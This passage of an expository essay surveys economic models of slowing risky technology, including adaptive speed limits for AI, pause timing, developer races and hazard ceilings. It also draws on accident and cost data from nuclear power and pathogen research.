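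The firm knows at least as much as the regulator at every point on the grid. As in the model of the hard cap, it is also less cautious than society. To set the limit, the regulator solves what Koh and Sanguanmoo call the *direct control problem*. She works out how far she would take the technology in each period if she ran it herself using only public information. Her answer for each period, which can depend on the evidence so far, becomes the highest level the firm may reach. Below that level the firm pays no tax and gets no subsidy.

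The name "speed limit" is slightly misleading because the rule limits the level at each date. A firm that has fallen behind may therefore catch up in a single period if no bad news appears on the way.

### A three-period example

The numbers in this example are invented. A technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it produces a gain of 1 per period at level 1 and 3 at level 2. If it is harmful, it causes a loss of 1 per period at level 1 and 10 at level 2. Half of harmful technologies produce a public warning by the start of period 2, and the rest do so by the start of period 3. For simplicity, the warnings depend only on the passage of time.

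| Plan | Total if safe | Average total if harmful | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 from the start | 9 | −30 | 1.2 |
| Level 1, then level 2 from period 2 unless there is a warning | 7 | −12 | 3.2 |
| Level 1, then level 2 in period 3 unless there is a warning | 5 | −3 | 3.4 |
| Level 1 throughout | 3 | −3 | 1.8 |

The third plan is the best. (Staying at level 0 in the first period is worth at most 3.0.) If no warning comes in period 1, the technology is 89 percent likely to be safe, and moving up to level 2 would bring an expected 1.56 in period 2, twice as much as staying at level 1. The planner should still stay at level 1, because a warning may come before period 3, and she couldn't act on it if she were already stuck at level 2.

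A firm that keeps all the gains and bears a tenth of the harm would go straight to level 2 if nobody stopped it. It would expect to earn 6.6, and society would get 1.2. Under the speed limit, the firm cannot go above level 1 in the first two periods, and it may move to level 2 in the third if no warning has appeared. Society then gets 3.4.

### Why firms' private knowledge does no harm

No other rule has a better worst-case guarantee than this adaptive speed limit, whatever the firm may privately learn (Theorem 1). The result also holds if the regulator doesn't know how much less cautious the firm is than society.

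The proof resembles the one for the hard cap. If the firm knows only what the regulator knows, no rule can guarantee more than direct control, which is worth 3.4 in the example. If the firm knows more, it can depart from the speed limit only by going slower. A firm that is less cautious than society will hold back, for example to keep the option of stopping, only when society benefits too. The new difficulty is showing that this holds over many periods, because a slower start also changes what the firm does later. The proof works backwards from the last period to rule out a later loss that cancels the benefit.

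Suppose the firm in the example has a private test that detects half of harmful technologies before period 1. When the test finds a problem, the firm stays at level 0, because even a tenth of the harm would be a loss. Society's expected payoff rises from 3.4 to 3.7, and the regulator doesn't need to know the test exists.

### Why the regulator would keep to the limit

When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee (Theorem 2). A rule is *time-consistent* here if the regulator never reaches a point where she could replace the rest of it with something that is never worse for society and sometimes better.

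Koh and Sanguanmoo first show that every rule with the best guarantee must set the same limits and let the firm go up to them without penalty. The only remaining alternatives to the speed limit are rules that reward the firm for moving up. Suppose the regulator promises the firm in the example a payment of 1 for reaching level 1. If the firm privately knows that the technology is harmful, it expects to lose only 0.3 over three periods, so it takes the money and society loses 3. Just before the firm moves, the regulator would do better to cancel the payment, because the firm would then stay out if it had bad news. The proof applies this reasoning first to the last period and the highest level, then works backwards, removing every reward until only the speed limit is left.

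The theorem doesn't solve the problem that Guerreiro and colleagues describe. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, developing a technology costs nothing, so the regulator never faces a firm that has already spent $10 billion on a product and wants permission to sell it. The regulator's aims also stay the same over time, whereas a real agency's aims can change when its leadership changes after an election.

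### Was the 2023 pause letter premature?

In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On the grid, this would have kept the level fixed while time passed. Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, think the call looks premature in hindsight because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by then, and building them had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. They add that we may still be some distance from needing any policy at all.

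The point about learning by doing is fair, but hindsight is a poor test of a pause. In the example, the regulator holds the technology at level 1 in period 2 even without a warning. In nine such cases, eight technologies turn out to be safe, and the pause gives up 2 each time, or 16 in total. The ninth is harmful, and the pause saves 18. Most people looking back on a pause would call it a mistake, although it was the right decision on average.

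A few quiet years also tell us little about a tail risk, as the earlier example of five quiet stages showed. But none of this shows that the pause was a good idea. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems describe the form of a good rule, and they leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. In the example, if the loss at level 2 were 8 instead of 10, it would be better to move up in period 2. (Safety researchers could also use the extra time to make the technology less dangerous, which a later section considers.)

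### Monitoring and politics

The regulator needs to measure the technology's level in every period. For AI, the computation used in training is relatively easy to measure, but engineers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a rule that let companies double their computation each year would let them quadruple their effective scale each year.

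An adaptive limit also needs trustworthy evidence. In the model, public information arrives on its own, and the firm can't hide or distort it. In practice, AI companies run many of the tests a regulator would rely on, and a company that wants a higher limit has a reason to choose tests its system will pass. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that governments would need to invest heavily in their own computing power and expertise. They cite a 2024 count in which industry alone had developed 71 large-scale AI models and governments two.

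Each revision of the limit is also an opportunity for lobbying. A company can point to a year without accidents and ask for a higher limit, and a government that wants to win a technological race may agree too quickly. A frightened public may push for a lower limit after an accident that has little to do with the real danger.

We can use the example to compare a revisable limit with a fixed cap at level 1, which is worth 1.8. Suppose there is some chance that political pressure leads the regulator to allow level 2 from the start. The revisable limit is still better unless that chance is above 73 percent. But if a harmful technology lost 100 per period at level 2 instead of 10, the fixed cap would be better whenever the chance was above about 3 percent. The risk of political interference therefore matters much more when the tail is severe. (This comparison assumes that the fixed cap would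 withstand the same pressure, which is plausible only if it is much harder to change, for instance because changing it would take a new law.)

A legislature could write the schedule in advance and specify which test results would raise the limit and which would freeze it. This would leave less to lobby over. But nobody can list all the evidence that might matter, and the more the legislature settles beforehand, the less the limit can respond to what people learn.

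## What a pause achieves when safety research is uncertain and rivals continue

In the models so far, delay helps because it gives people time to find out whether a technology is dangerous. Safety researchers can also use the time to make it less dangerous. But nobody knows how much their research achieves, the existing technology stays in use while they work, and a rival may continue development.

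### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. *State risk* grows with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of asteroid strikes, since the chance that one has happened rises the longer we wait. *Step risk* comes from a single event, regardless of how long people waited before it. Running the current AI model creates state risk, while training a more capable one creates step risk.

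Suppose AI must pass through ten levels of capability before the danger ends. Each month adds 0.005 to the cumulative hazard, and each step up a level adds 0.02 (the numbers are invented). At one level a month, the months add 0.05 in total and the steps add 0.20, which gives a 22 percent chance of disaster. If a regulator slows development to one level every three months, the steps still add 0.20 but the months add 0.15, and the chance of disaster rises to 30 percent.

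A complete pause postpones the steps in AI development, but the company still has to take them afterwards, and customers go on using the current model during the pause. Delay also prolongs our exposure to other dangers that a safe AI might have prevented. A slowdown therefore lowers the total risk only if the extra time makes each month or each step less dangerous.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

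In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole. They object to models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology such as nuclear weapons already exists, stagnation leaves society exposed to it indefinitely. Even a 0.1 percent annual risk of disaster adds up to a 63 percent chance over a thousand years.

Growth can shorten this exposure by bringing forward inventions that reduce the danger and by making people richer, which, as in Jones's model, makes them more willing to give up consumption for safety. Danger may first rise and then fall as society gets richer, a pattern economists call a *Kuznets curve*.

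Suppose a society will spend enough on safety to end the danger once its income has quadrupled. Quadrupling takes 70 years at 2 percent growth and 35 years at 4 percent. If faster growth raises the yearly hazard from 0.1 to 0.15 percent, the cumulative hazard still falls from 7 percent to about 5 percent. Faster growth would increase the cumulative hazard only if it more than doubled the yearly hazard.

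That could happen if rapid steps are more dangerous than slow ones. In the example with ten levels, suppose each step's hazard is proportional to the speed of development and is still 0.02 at one level a month.

| Levels per month | Hazard from time | Hazard from steps | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 22% |
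| 2 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 35% |

The safest speed here is half a level a month. Below that speed, faster development makes society both richer and safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high.

This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but a weaker one against slowing AI in particular. The model assumes that all technology speeds up or slows down together, but a government could slow capability research and let safety research continue. The wealth effect also requires somebody to spend the money on safety, and a developer who bears only a tenth of the harm has little reason to do so. And if every new level of technology were more dangerous than the last, reaching the next one sooner would not reduce the danger.

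### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch an AI far more capable than people. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Compared with never launching, an immediate launch raises average life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

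(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. Safety research makes a later launch less risky, but about 2.5 percent of people die each year before it happens. If the risk falls by a constant percentage each year, his assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

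p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The next table uses this formula with a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | already low enough | none |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
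| 20% | 10% | 7 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years |
| 90% | 1% | 2 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety research progresses quickly and pointless if it progresses very slowly. Bostrom finds the same pattern, and most of the delays he finds optimal are under ten years. Discounting the future lengthens the wait because it makes centuries of extra life less valuable. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the wait in the first row becomes about 22 years.

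These answers depend heavily on whose lives count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching with other threats to humanity as a whole, so it leaves out ordinary deaths, which don't end humanity. If those other threats carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and the risk from AI falls by 20 percent a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest after a wait of 21 years, three times as long as in the table.

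Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. When he posted the paper on a forum, he stressed that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors. The 97 percent figure is also based on average life expectancy, which few people would use as a decision rule. At a 96 percent risk of death, life expectancy rises only because the average includes a small chance of living for 1,400 years.

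In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing advanced AI quickly until it is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways to slow American AI companies. Two are the temporary pause and the monthly limit on existential risk discussed earlier. A third requires companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The fourth lets companies use only models at least nine months old in their AI research. The group thinks the risk limit would be best if independent assessors could apply it competently. The minimum shares would add most of the extra time while AI capabilities are low, when it is least useful.

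Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to delay each level of capability by no more than 12 months compared with full-speed development. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need roughly 12 months to catch up if American development halted.

In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed they get 45, 50 and 5 percent, and the total doubles every six months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model safer:

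hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

State hazard here is per month, step hazard is per unit of capability, and adding 0.69 to S halves the total.

The scenario begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which means about a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492 a month that Gan sets for three companies together.

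To get under the ceiling, researchers must halve the hazard 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 months (using unrounded figures). The deadline allows 30 months, 12 more than the 18 that development takes at full speed. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

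That minimum leaves no computing power for development, so a workable plan requires somewhat higher productivity. Gan's plan spends the first 12 months entirely on safety, then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it and the rest can go to safety research.

This plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in his full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. They lose all of the value from the first two years, because the company doesn't serve them until month 30.

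| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for | Can she keep both promises? | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

The last row is cheaper because the company needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research and can serve some customers afterwards.

Gan's paper is a preprint, and its main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The group offered the figures of 18 months and 75 percent as a worked example. It also guessed that a risk limit could lower the 75 percent to about 40 percent, and Gan used this guess to set the productivity of safety research. The 0.57 threshold is a fraction of that productivity, which nobody has measured.

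If the risk at full speed were below 75 percent, the threshold would stay the same as long as the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion. It matters more whether safety knowledge gained on early models still applies to later ones. If half of that knowledge no longer applies, the 12-month plan fails even at the productivity Gan assumes.

The ceiling alone is also a weak guarantee. If the companies stayed exactly at it for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77 percent. Under the plan, the chance is 8 percent because the hazard is much lower than the ceiling in most months.

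### If safety research achieves little

When safety research achieves nothing, most slowdowns in Gan's scenario raise the chance of catastrophe, as in the example with ten levels. Minimum shares of computing power that use up the year's delay raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points. Restricting research to older models raises it by 16.8 points, because the restriction adds time late in the process, when state risk is highest.

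Even then, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 percentage points. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so afterwards the company passes through the most dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. Critics of pauses call this build-up of unused computing power an *overhang*. The benefit disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8, when the current model is already dangerous. A pause at any date could also do more harm than good if rapid steps are more dangerous than slow ones.

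If safety research does work, an early pause is mostly the best choice in Gan's scenario, contrary to Bostrom's advice. A twelve-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start cuts it further. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also fades. If productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

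The choice of rule determines what remains uncertain, as in Weitzman's comparison of taxes and limits. If the regulator sets minimum shares of computing power, she knows how long the delay will be but not how dangerous the result is. If she instead sets a ceiling on the hazard, she doesn't know how long the delay will be. At half the assumed productivity, staying under Gan's ceiling takes 25 months longer than proceeding at full speed, and at a quarter it takes 52 months longer.

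A company can also do more safety research without slowing down if it takes the computing power from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that this could lower the risk from 75 to 51 percent. The company would keep its full lead, but customers would lose 11.5 percent of their services during the 18 months.

### Why developers race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of an AI race. In it, developers choose once how much safety to give up for speed, and the wish to finish first can lead them to give up too much. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, also models a single choice between speed and safety, and considers what a planner would choose as well as what firms would.

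In a hypothetical race, two developers compete for a prize worth 100. A careful winner causes a disaster 10 percent of the time and a hasty one 30 percent, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, but if both are careful or both are hasty, each has an even chance of winning. If both are careful, each expects 45. Either could raise its expected payoff to 70 by being hasty while the other stays careful, so both are hasty and each expects only 35.

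Now suppose that the loser gets 60 if there is no disaster. When both developers are careful, each expects 72 and would expect only 70 by switching to haste, so careful development is now stable. A race is also stable, because a developer facing a hasty rival expects 56 if it is hasty too and 42 if it is careful. Which outcome occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

In these models nobody can react to a rival's move. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time (Koh also coauthored the work on hard caps). Safety advances at a steady fraction g of the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. This is a state risk, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up. Each firm can *race* at top speed or *pace* itself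 to stay level with safety.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down. Suppose α is 40 percent a year, β is 20 percent, safety advances at half the top speed, and the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The firms then behave as follows.

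| Yearly hazard when AI is ahead of safety | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing; a lasting safe pace is impossible |
| 10% to 20% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Pacing; racing is no longer stable |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but one firm can't bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if a firm with a small lead slowed until its rival caught up, both would then race. The leader's expected profit would be about 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced from the start, so it doesn't slow down. A credible agreement could help without forcing either firm to act against its interests.

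If the yearly chance of disaster is below 10 percent, an agreement on pacing would need outside enforcement. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they would keep racing even at a 9 percent yearly chance of a disaster that might kill millions of people. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms then give up less growth to stay level with safety.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its progress for nine months can race during that time and gain the equivalent of 4.5 months of development at top speed before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing then lasts only if firms discover cheating soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay in detecting cheating.

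Their model has only two firms, and safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies several laboratories, each bearing only part of the hazard its speed adds. In his illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on research.

### When only one side pauses

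Suppose a leading developer would cause a catastrophe with probability 30 percent at full speed, or 15 percent after a year's pause. A less careful rival would cause one with probability 60 percent. If the rival can't catch up within the year, the pause halves the risk. If it certainly can, the pause doubles the risk. The pause lowers the total risk if the chance of the rival overtaking is below

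(30 − 15)/(60 − 15) = 1/3

If the rival's risk were 90 percent, the limit would be 1 in 5. If that risk were 30 percent or less, the pause couldn't raise the risk of catastrophe, although the leader might have other reasons to mind losing. So people who oppose a pause because of a rival have to argue that the rival is both close behind and more dangerous.

The rival's speed may also depend on the leader's. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by other governments, so China might soon steal a stronger American model. The group also says the United States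 could speed up again if China came close.

The longer the lead, the less productive safety research has to be. If the rival needed only six months to catch up, Gan's company would have 24 months instead of 30, and the minimum productivity needed to meet his ceiling would rise from 0.57 to 0.72 of the assumed level. An international agreement that allowed three years of delay would lower the minimum to 0.32. But the AI Futures Project warns that a long agreement could leave a lot of computing power unused, so AI might advance very quickly if the agreement broke down.

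## What caution has cost and prevented in nuclear power and pathogen research

Most of the models discussed so far used guessed or invented numbers. Nuclear power and research on dangerous viruses provide some real data, because both have had accidents, pauses and bans. Their records give rough estimates of how heavy the tail of losses is and what people lose when a government stops a technology, two questions the models leave open.

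### How often reactors fail badly

Nuclear engineers estimate accident risk by listing the ways a plant could fail, giving each step a probability and combining the probabilities. The main result is the *core damage frequency*. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) explains that its reciprocal is the expected time between accidents that damage a reactor's core. Engineers using this method usually assume that whatever starts an accident is independent of the state of the plant's defences.

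Assuming that failures are independent can greatly understate the risk of losing backup power. Suppose a severe flood strikes a plant once in 1,000 years, and each of its two backup generators fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both generators fail during a flood once in 10 million years. If the flood itself disables both, they fail together once in 1,000 years. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators.

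The alternative is to start from past accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents at reactors, fuel plants and other nuclear sites between 1946 and 2014 that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. For each, they added up the property damage, cleanup, evacuation and other costs, plus $6 million for every death. Because small accidents often go unreported, they estimated accident frequency and the tail of the cost distribution only from accidents that cost more than $20 million.

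By 2015, the rate of such accidents had fallen substantially since the 1970s, to 0.002–0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. For accidents after 1980, the estimated tail exponent of losses is about 0.55, which is low enough to make the average loss infinite unless there is a limit on how large an accident can be.

We can use these figures to estimate how often to expect another Fukushima, which cost $166 billion by their count. The share of $20 million accidents that grow this large is

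(20/166,000)^0.55 ≈ 0.007

At one accident a year, that means a Fukushima-scale accident about every 140 years, with a 50 percent chance of one within a century. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), by the same three researchers, gives a 50 percent chance of one every 60 to 150 years, depending on the assumptions. Their plain-language summary, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016), puts the standard error of such estimates at about 50 percent.

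They also calculated that the average yearly loss is about $1.5 billion if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the worst could be ten times as costly. They call this outlook dire and compare the first figure with the cost of building a reactor. But the world's reactors produce roughly 2,500 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the loss is about 0.06 to 0.22 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is a small part of the price of electricity, although people near a damaged plant would bear a disproportionate share of the loss.

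### Does the tail estimate hold up?

The exponent of 0.55 comes from 59 accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 percent of the damage in the later dataset. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found an exponent of about 0.7 in an earlier set of accidents, so the tail looks heavy in both datasets. In that comparison, losses much above $1 billion had almost no probability under the engineers' method, but the actual losses showed no such limit.

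Wheatley and his coauthors also look for *dragon kings*, disasters even larger than the power law for ordinary accidents would predict. They suspect that some accidents become uncontrollable past a certain point. Four radiation releases, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, form a cluster, and a statistical test supports treating them separately (p = 0.04). The evidence for dragon kings in accident costs is weak, with p-values of around 0.1.

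After Three Mile Island in 1979, the median cost of a nuclear accident fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety systems may reduce the number of moderate accidents while extreme ones remain possible. Operators also began to report more small accidents, which would lower the median even if safety had not improved.

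Defenders of the engineering method reply that most plant studies deliberately leave out some dangers, such as external events, so a gap between their figures and the worldwide record doesn't discredit the method. Others say that past accidents can't yield a stable probability because no two reactors are alike and operators fix whatever caused the last accident. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same difficulty with firms that learn, yet still find regularities in those firms' losses. This answer is fair for the frequency of ordinary accidents but less convincing for the tail, because one redesign after Fukushima could have removed the main cause of the largest loss in the data.

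Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, used a much larger database of precursors, events that could have developed into accidents. They attribute 95 percent of the risk to factors outside the plant's systems. They calculate that new designs that address these factors could reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to about one in 300 years of operation of the world's reactors. Sornette also worked on the earlier studies, so this one isn't an independent check, but it does combine the two methods.

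### Closing reactors in Germany

After Fukushima, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors and set a deadline for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how the phase-out changed electricity production. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output, and they estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by fossil fuel air pollution.

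Their 2019 working paper gave a higher estimate, $12 billion a year. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), over 70 percent of this came from 1,100 excess deaths. That implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death, and a lower value would reduce the estimated cost.

Jarvis and colleagues say that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to conclude that the phase-out was worthwhile. We can check this roughly against the loss estimates above, although neither study does so. Germany's 17 reactors were about 4 percent of the 388 that Wheatley and colleagues counted. Their share of the world's average annual accident loss would be $66 million if Fukushima is the worst case, and $240 million if the worst case is ten times larger.

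German reactors stood closer to large populations than most. Wheatley and colleagues mention that an accident near New York or Zurich might cost tens of trillions of dollars. If the worst possible accident cost about $17 trillion, a hundred times as much as Fukushima, Germany's share of the expected accident cost would still be only $500 million to $700 million a year. For that share to reach €3 billion, the worst accident would have to cost hundreds of trillions of dollars, several times the world's yearly output. The heavy tail therefore matters, but not enough to justify the phase-out on these figures.

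The phase-out would have killed fewer people if Germany had closed coal plants first or required them to pollute less. The study measures what happened when Germany closed reactors while coal plants had spare capacity, so its results apply less to a country with plenty of clean power to replace its reactors.

### The halt in Japan

Japan stopped all its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and utilities burned more fossil fuel instead, which raised electricity prices. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. They found that higher prices led people to use less energy, and that more people died during very cold weather as a result.

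*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), a working paper, estimated that Japan's halt to nuclear power after the Fukushima accident caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of the country's population. Its abstract concluded that the halt had contributed to more deaths than the accident. A research brief on the study attributes an estimated 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and a projected 130 to radiation. If the halt had the same effect across the country, it would have caused about 4,600 deaths in four years, more than three times as many as the accident.

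That last step is an extrapolation, and the abstract of the published version leaves out the comparison with the accident. The government was also asking people to save electricity, so higher prices may not explain all the cold-weather deaths. Because the deaths came from people heating their homes less, help with winter bills could have prevented some of them while the reactors stayed off.

The evacuation was itself a precaution, yet it killed over nine times as many people as radiation is projected to kill. It may still have been justified, since it reduced people's exposure and officials didn't know how much worse the releases would get. But moving frail patients out of hospitals at short notice was dangerous, and planners can reduce that danger before the next accident.

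### Governments change their minds

Several governments have since reversed their policies. In February 2025, Japan's new energy plan dropped the goal of depending on nuclear power as little as possible, and in January 2026 Fukushima's operator restarted one of its reactors for the first time since the disaster. Belgium's parliament voted in May 2025 to repeal its phase-out law. The same month, President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor. In a referendum that August, a large majority voted to restart one, but the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate.

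Japan could reverse its nuclear halt relatively cheaply because it had kept many idle reactors in working order, which preserved the option value of restarting them. Germany gave up that option when it began dismantling its reactors, and would now have to rebuild much of what it closed.

### The tail of epidemics

Epidemics have a much longer record than reactors. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped in 1945 to include only epidemics that had run their course without vaccines or effective treatments. They defined an epidemic's *intensity* as its deaths per year divided by the world's population, and estimated a tail exponent of 0.71 for the distribution of intensity.

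To make a forecast, they combined the distribution of intensities with the number of epidemics that began in each period, which varied ninefold. The next table uses the rate from 2000 to 2019, and its last column applies their method for a 100-year lifetime to all three cases.

| Epidemic | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Average gap | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened, to mid-2021 | 0.33 | 59 years | 82% |
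| COVID-19 with eight times as many deaths | 2.63 | 209 years | 38% |
| 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 400 years | 22% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 38 percent lifetime chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, refers to the middle row, which represents COVID-19 without lockdowns and other countermeasures. For that row, the researchers used a multiplier of eight from models of some countries. An epidemic as intense as the one people actually lived through is more than twice as likely. The researchers also warn that extreme epidemics would become roughly three times as frequent if new diseases emerge three times as often, as recent trends suggest they may.

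These forecasts describe present-day epidemics using a distribution from before modern medicine. If vaccines now stop some epidemics early, the true gaps between severe ones are longer than forecast.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied total deaths instead of intensity. They used data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people, and estimated a tail exponent of 0.62 from the third or so that killed more than about 200,000. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so they transformed the data to include that limit and calculated a finite average of 7 million deaths per epidemic. The average in the raw data is lower, at 4.9 million, because the historical sample probably contains too few of the worst cases.

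They argue that forecasts of the average outcome should therefore never guide precautions. A heavy tail is plausible, but its exponent is uncertain. They estimate the exponent's reciprocal at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so the dividing line between a finite and an infinite average (1.0) is only 1.2 standard errors away. They also altered every death toll at random by up to 20 percent, and the exponent stayed below 1 each time. That test accounts for errors in the chronicles, but not for the small number of large epidemics.

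Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, challenged their claim. According to *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024), later analysis showed that other distributions, such as a lognormal with a cutoff, fit the data better than a power law. Under those distributions, the average is finite even without the population limit. The candidate distributions are hard to tell apart within the range of past epidemics. They differ mainly in the probability they assign to events worse than any on record, which is what regulators would most like to estimate.

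For pathogen research, these studies show how bad an outbreak could become, but not how often a laboratory would start one. A modified virus might also behave unlike any that evolved naturally.

### How likely is an escape?

In 2011, two research groups reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Supporters said such work could reveal which natural strains to watch. Critics feared that one infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. Work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities became known as *gain-of-function* research, though most research under that name is harmless.

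In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger. American laboratories had recorded four staff infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of high-containment work, or about 0.2 percent a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by a chance of roughly 5 to 60 percent that an infected worker would start an uncontainable outbreak, which gave a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory did this work. Multiplying by the possible death toll gave 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

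Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, replied in 2015 with a calculation for his own laboratory. He accounted for its special safeguards, including protective equipment, vaccinated staff and antiviral drugs, and concluded that an infection there would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is over 3 million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

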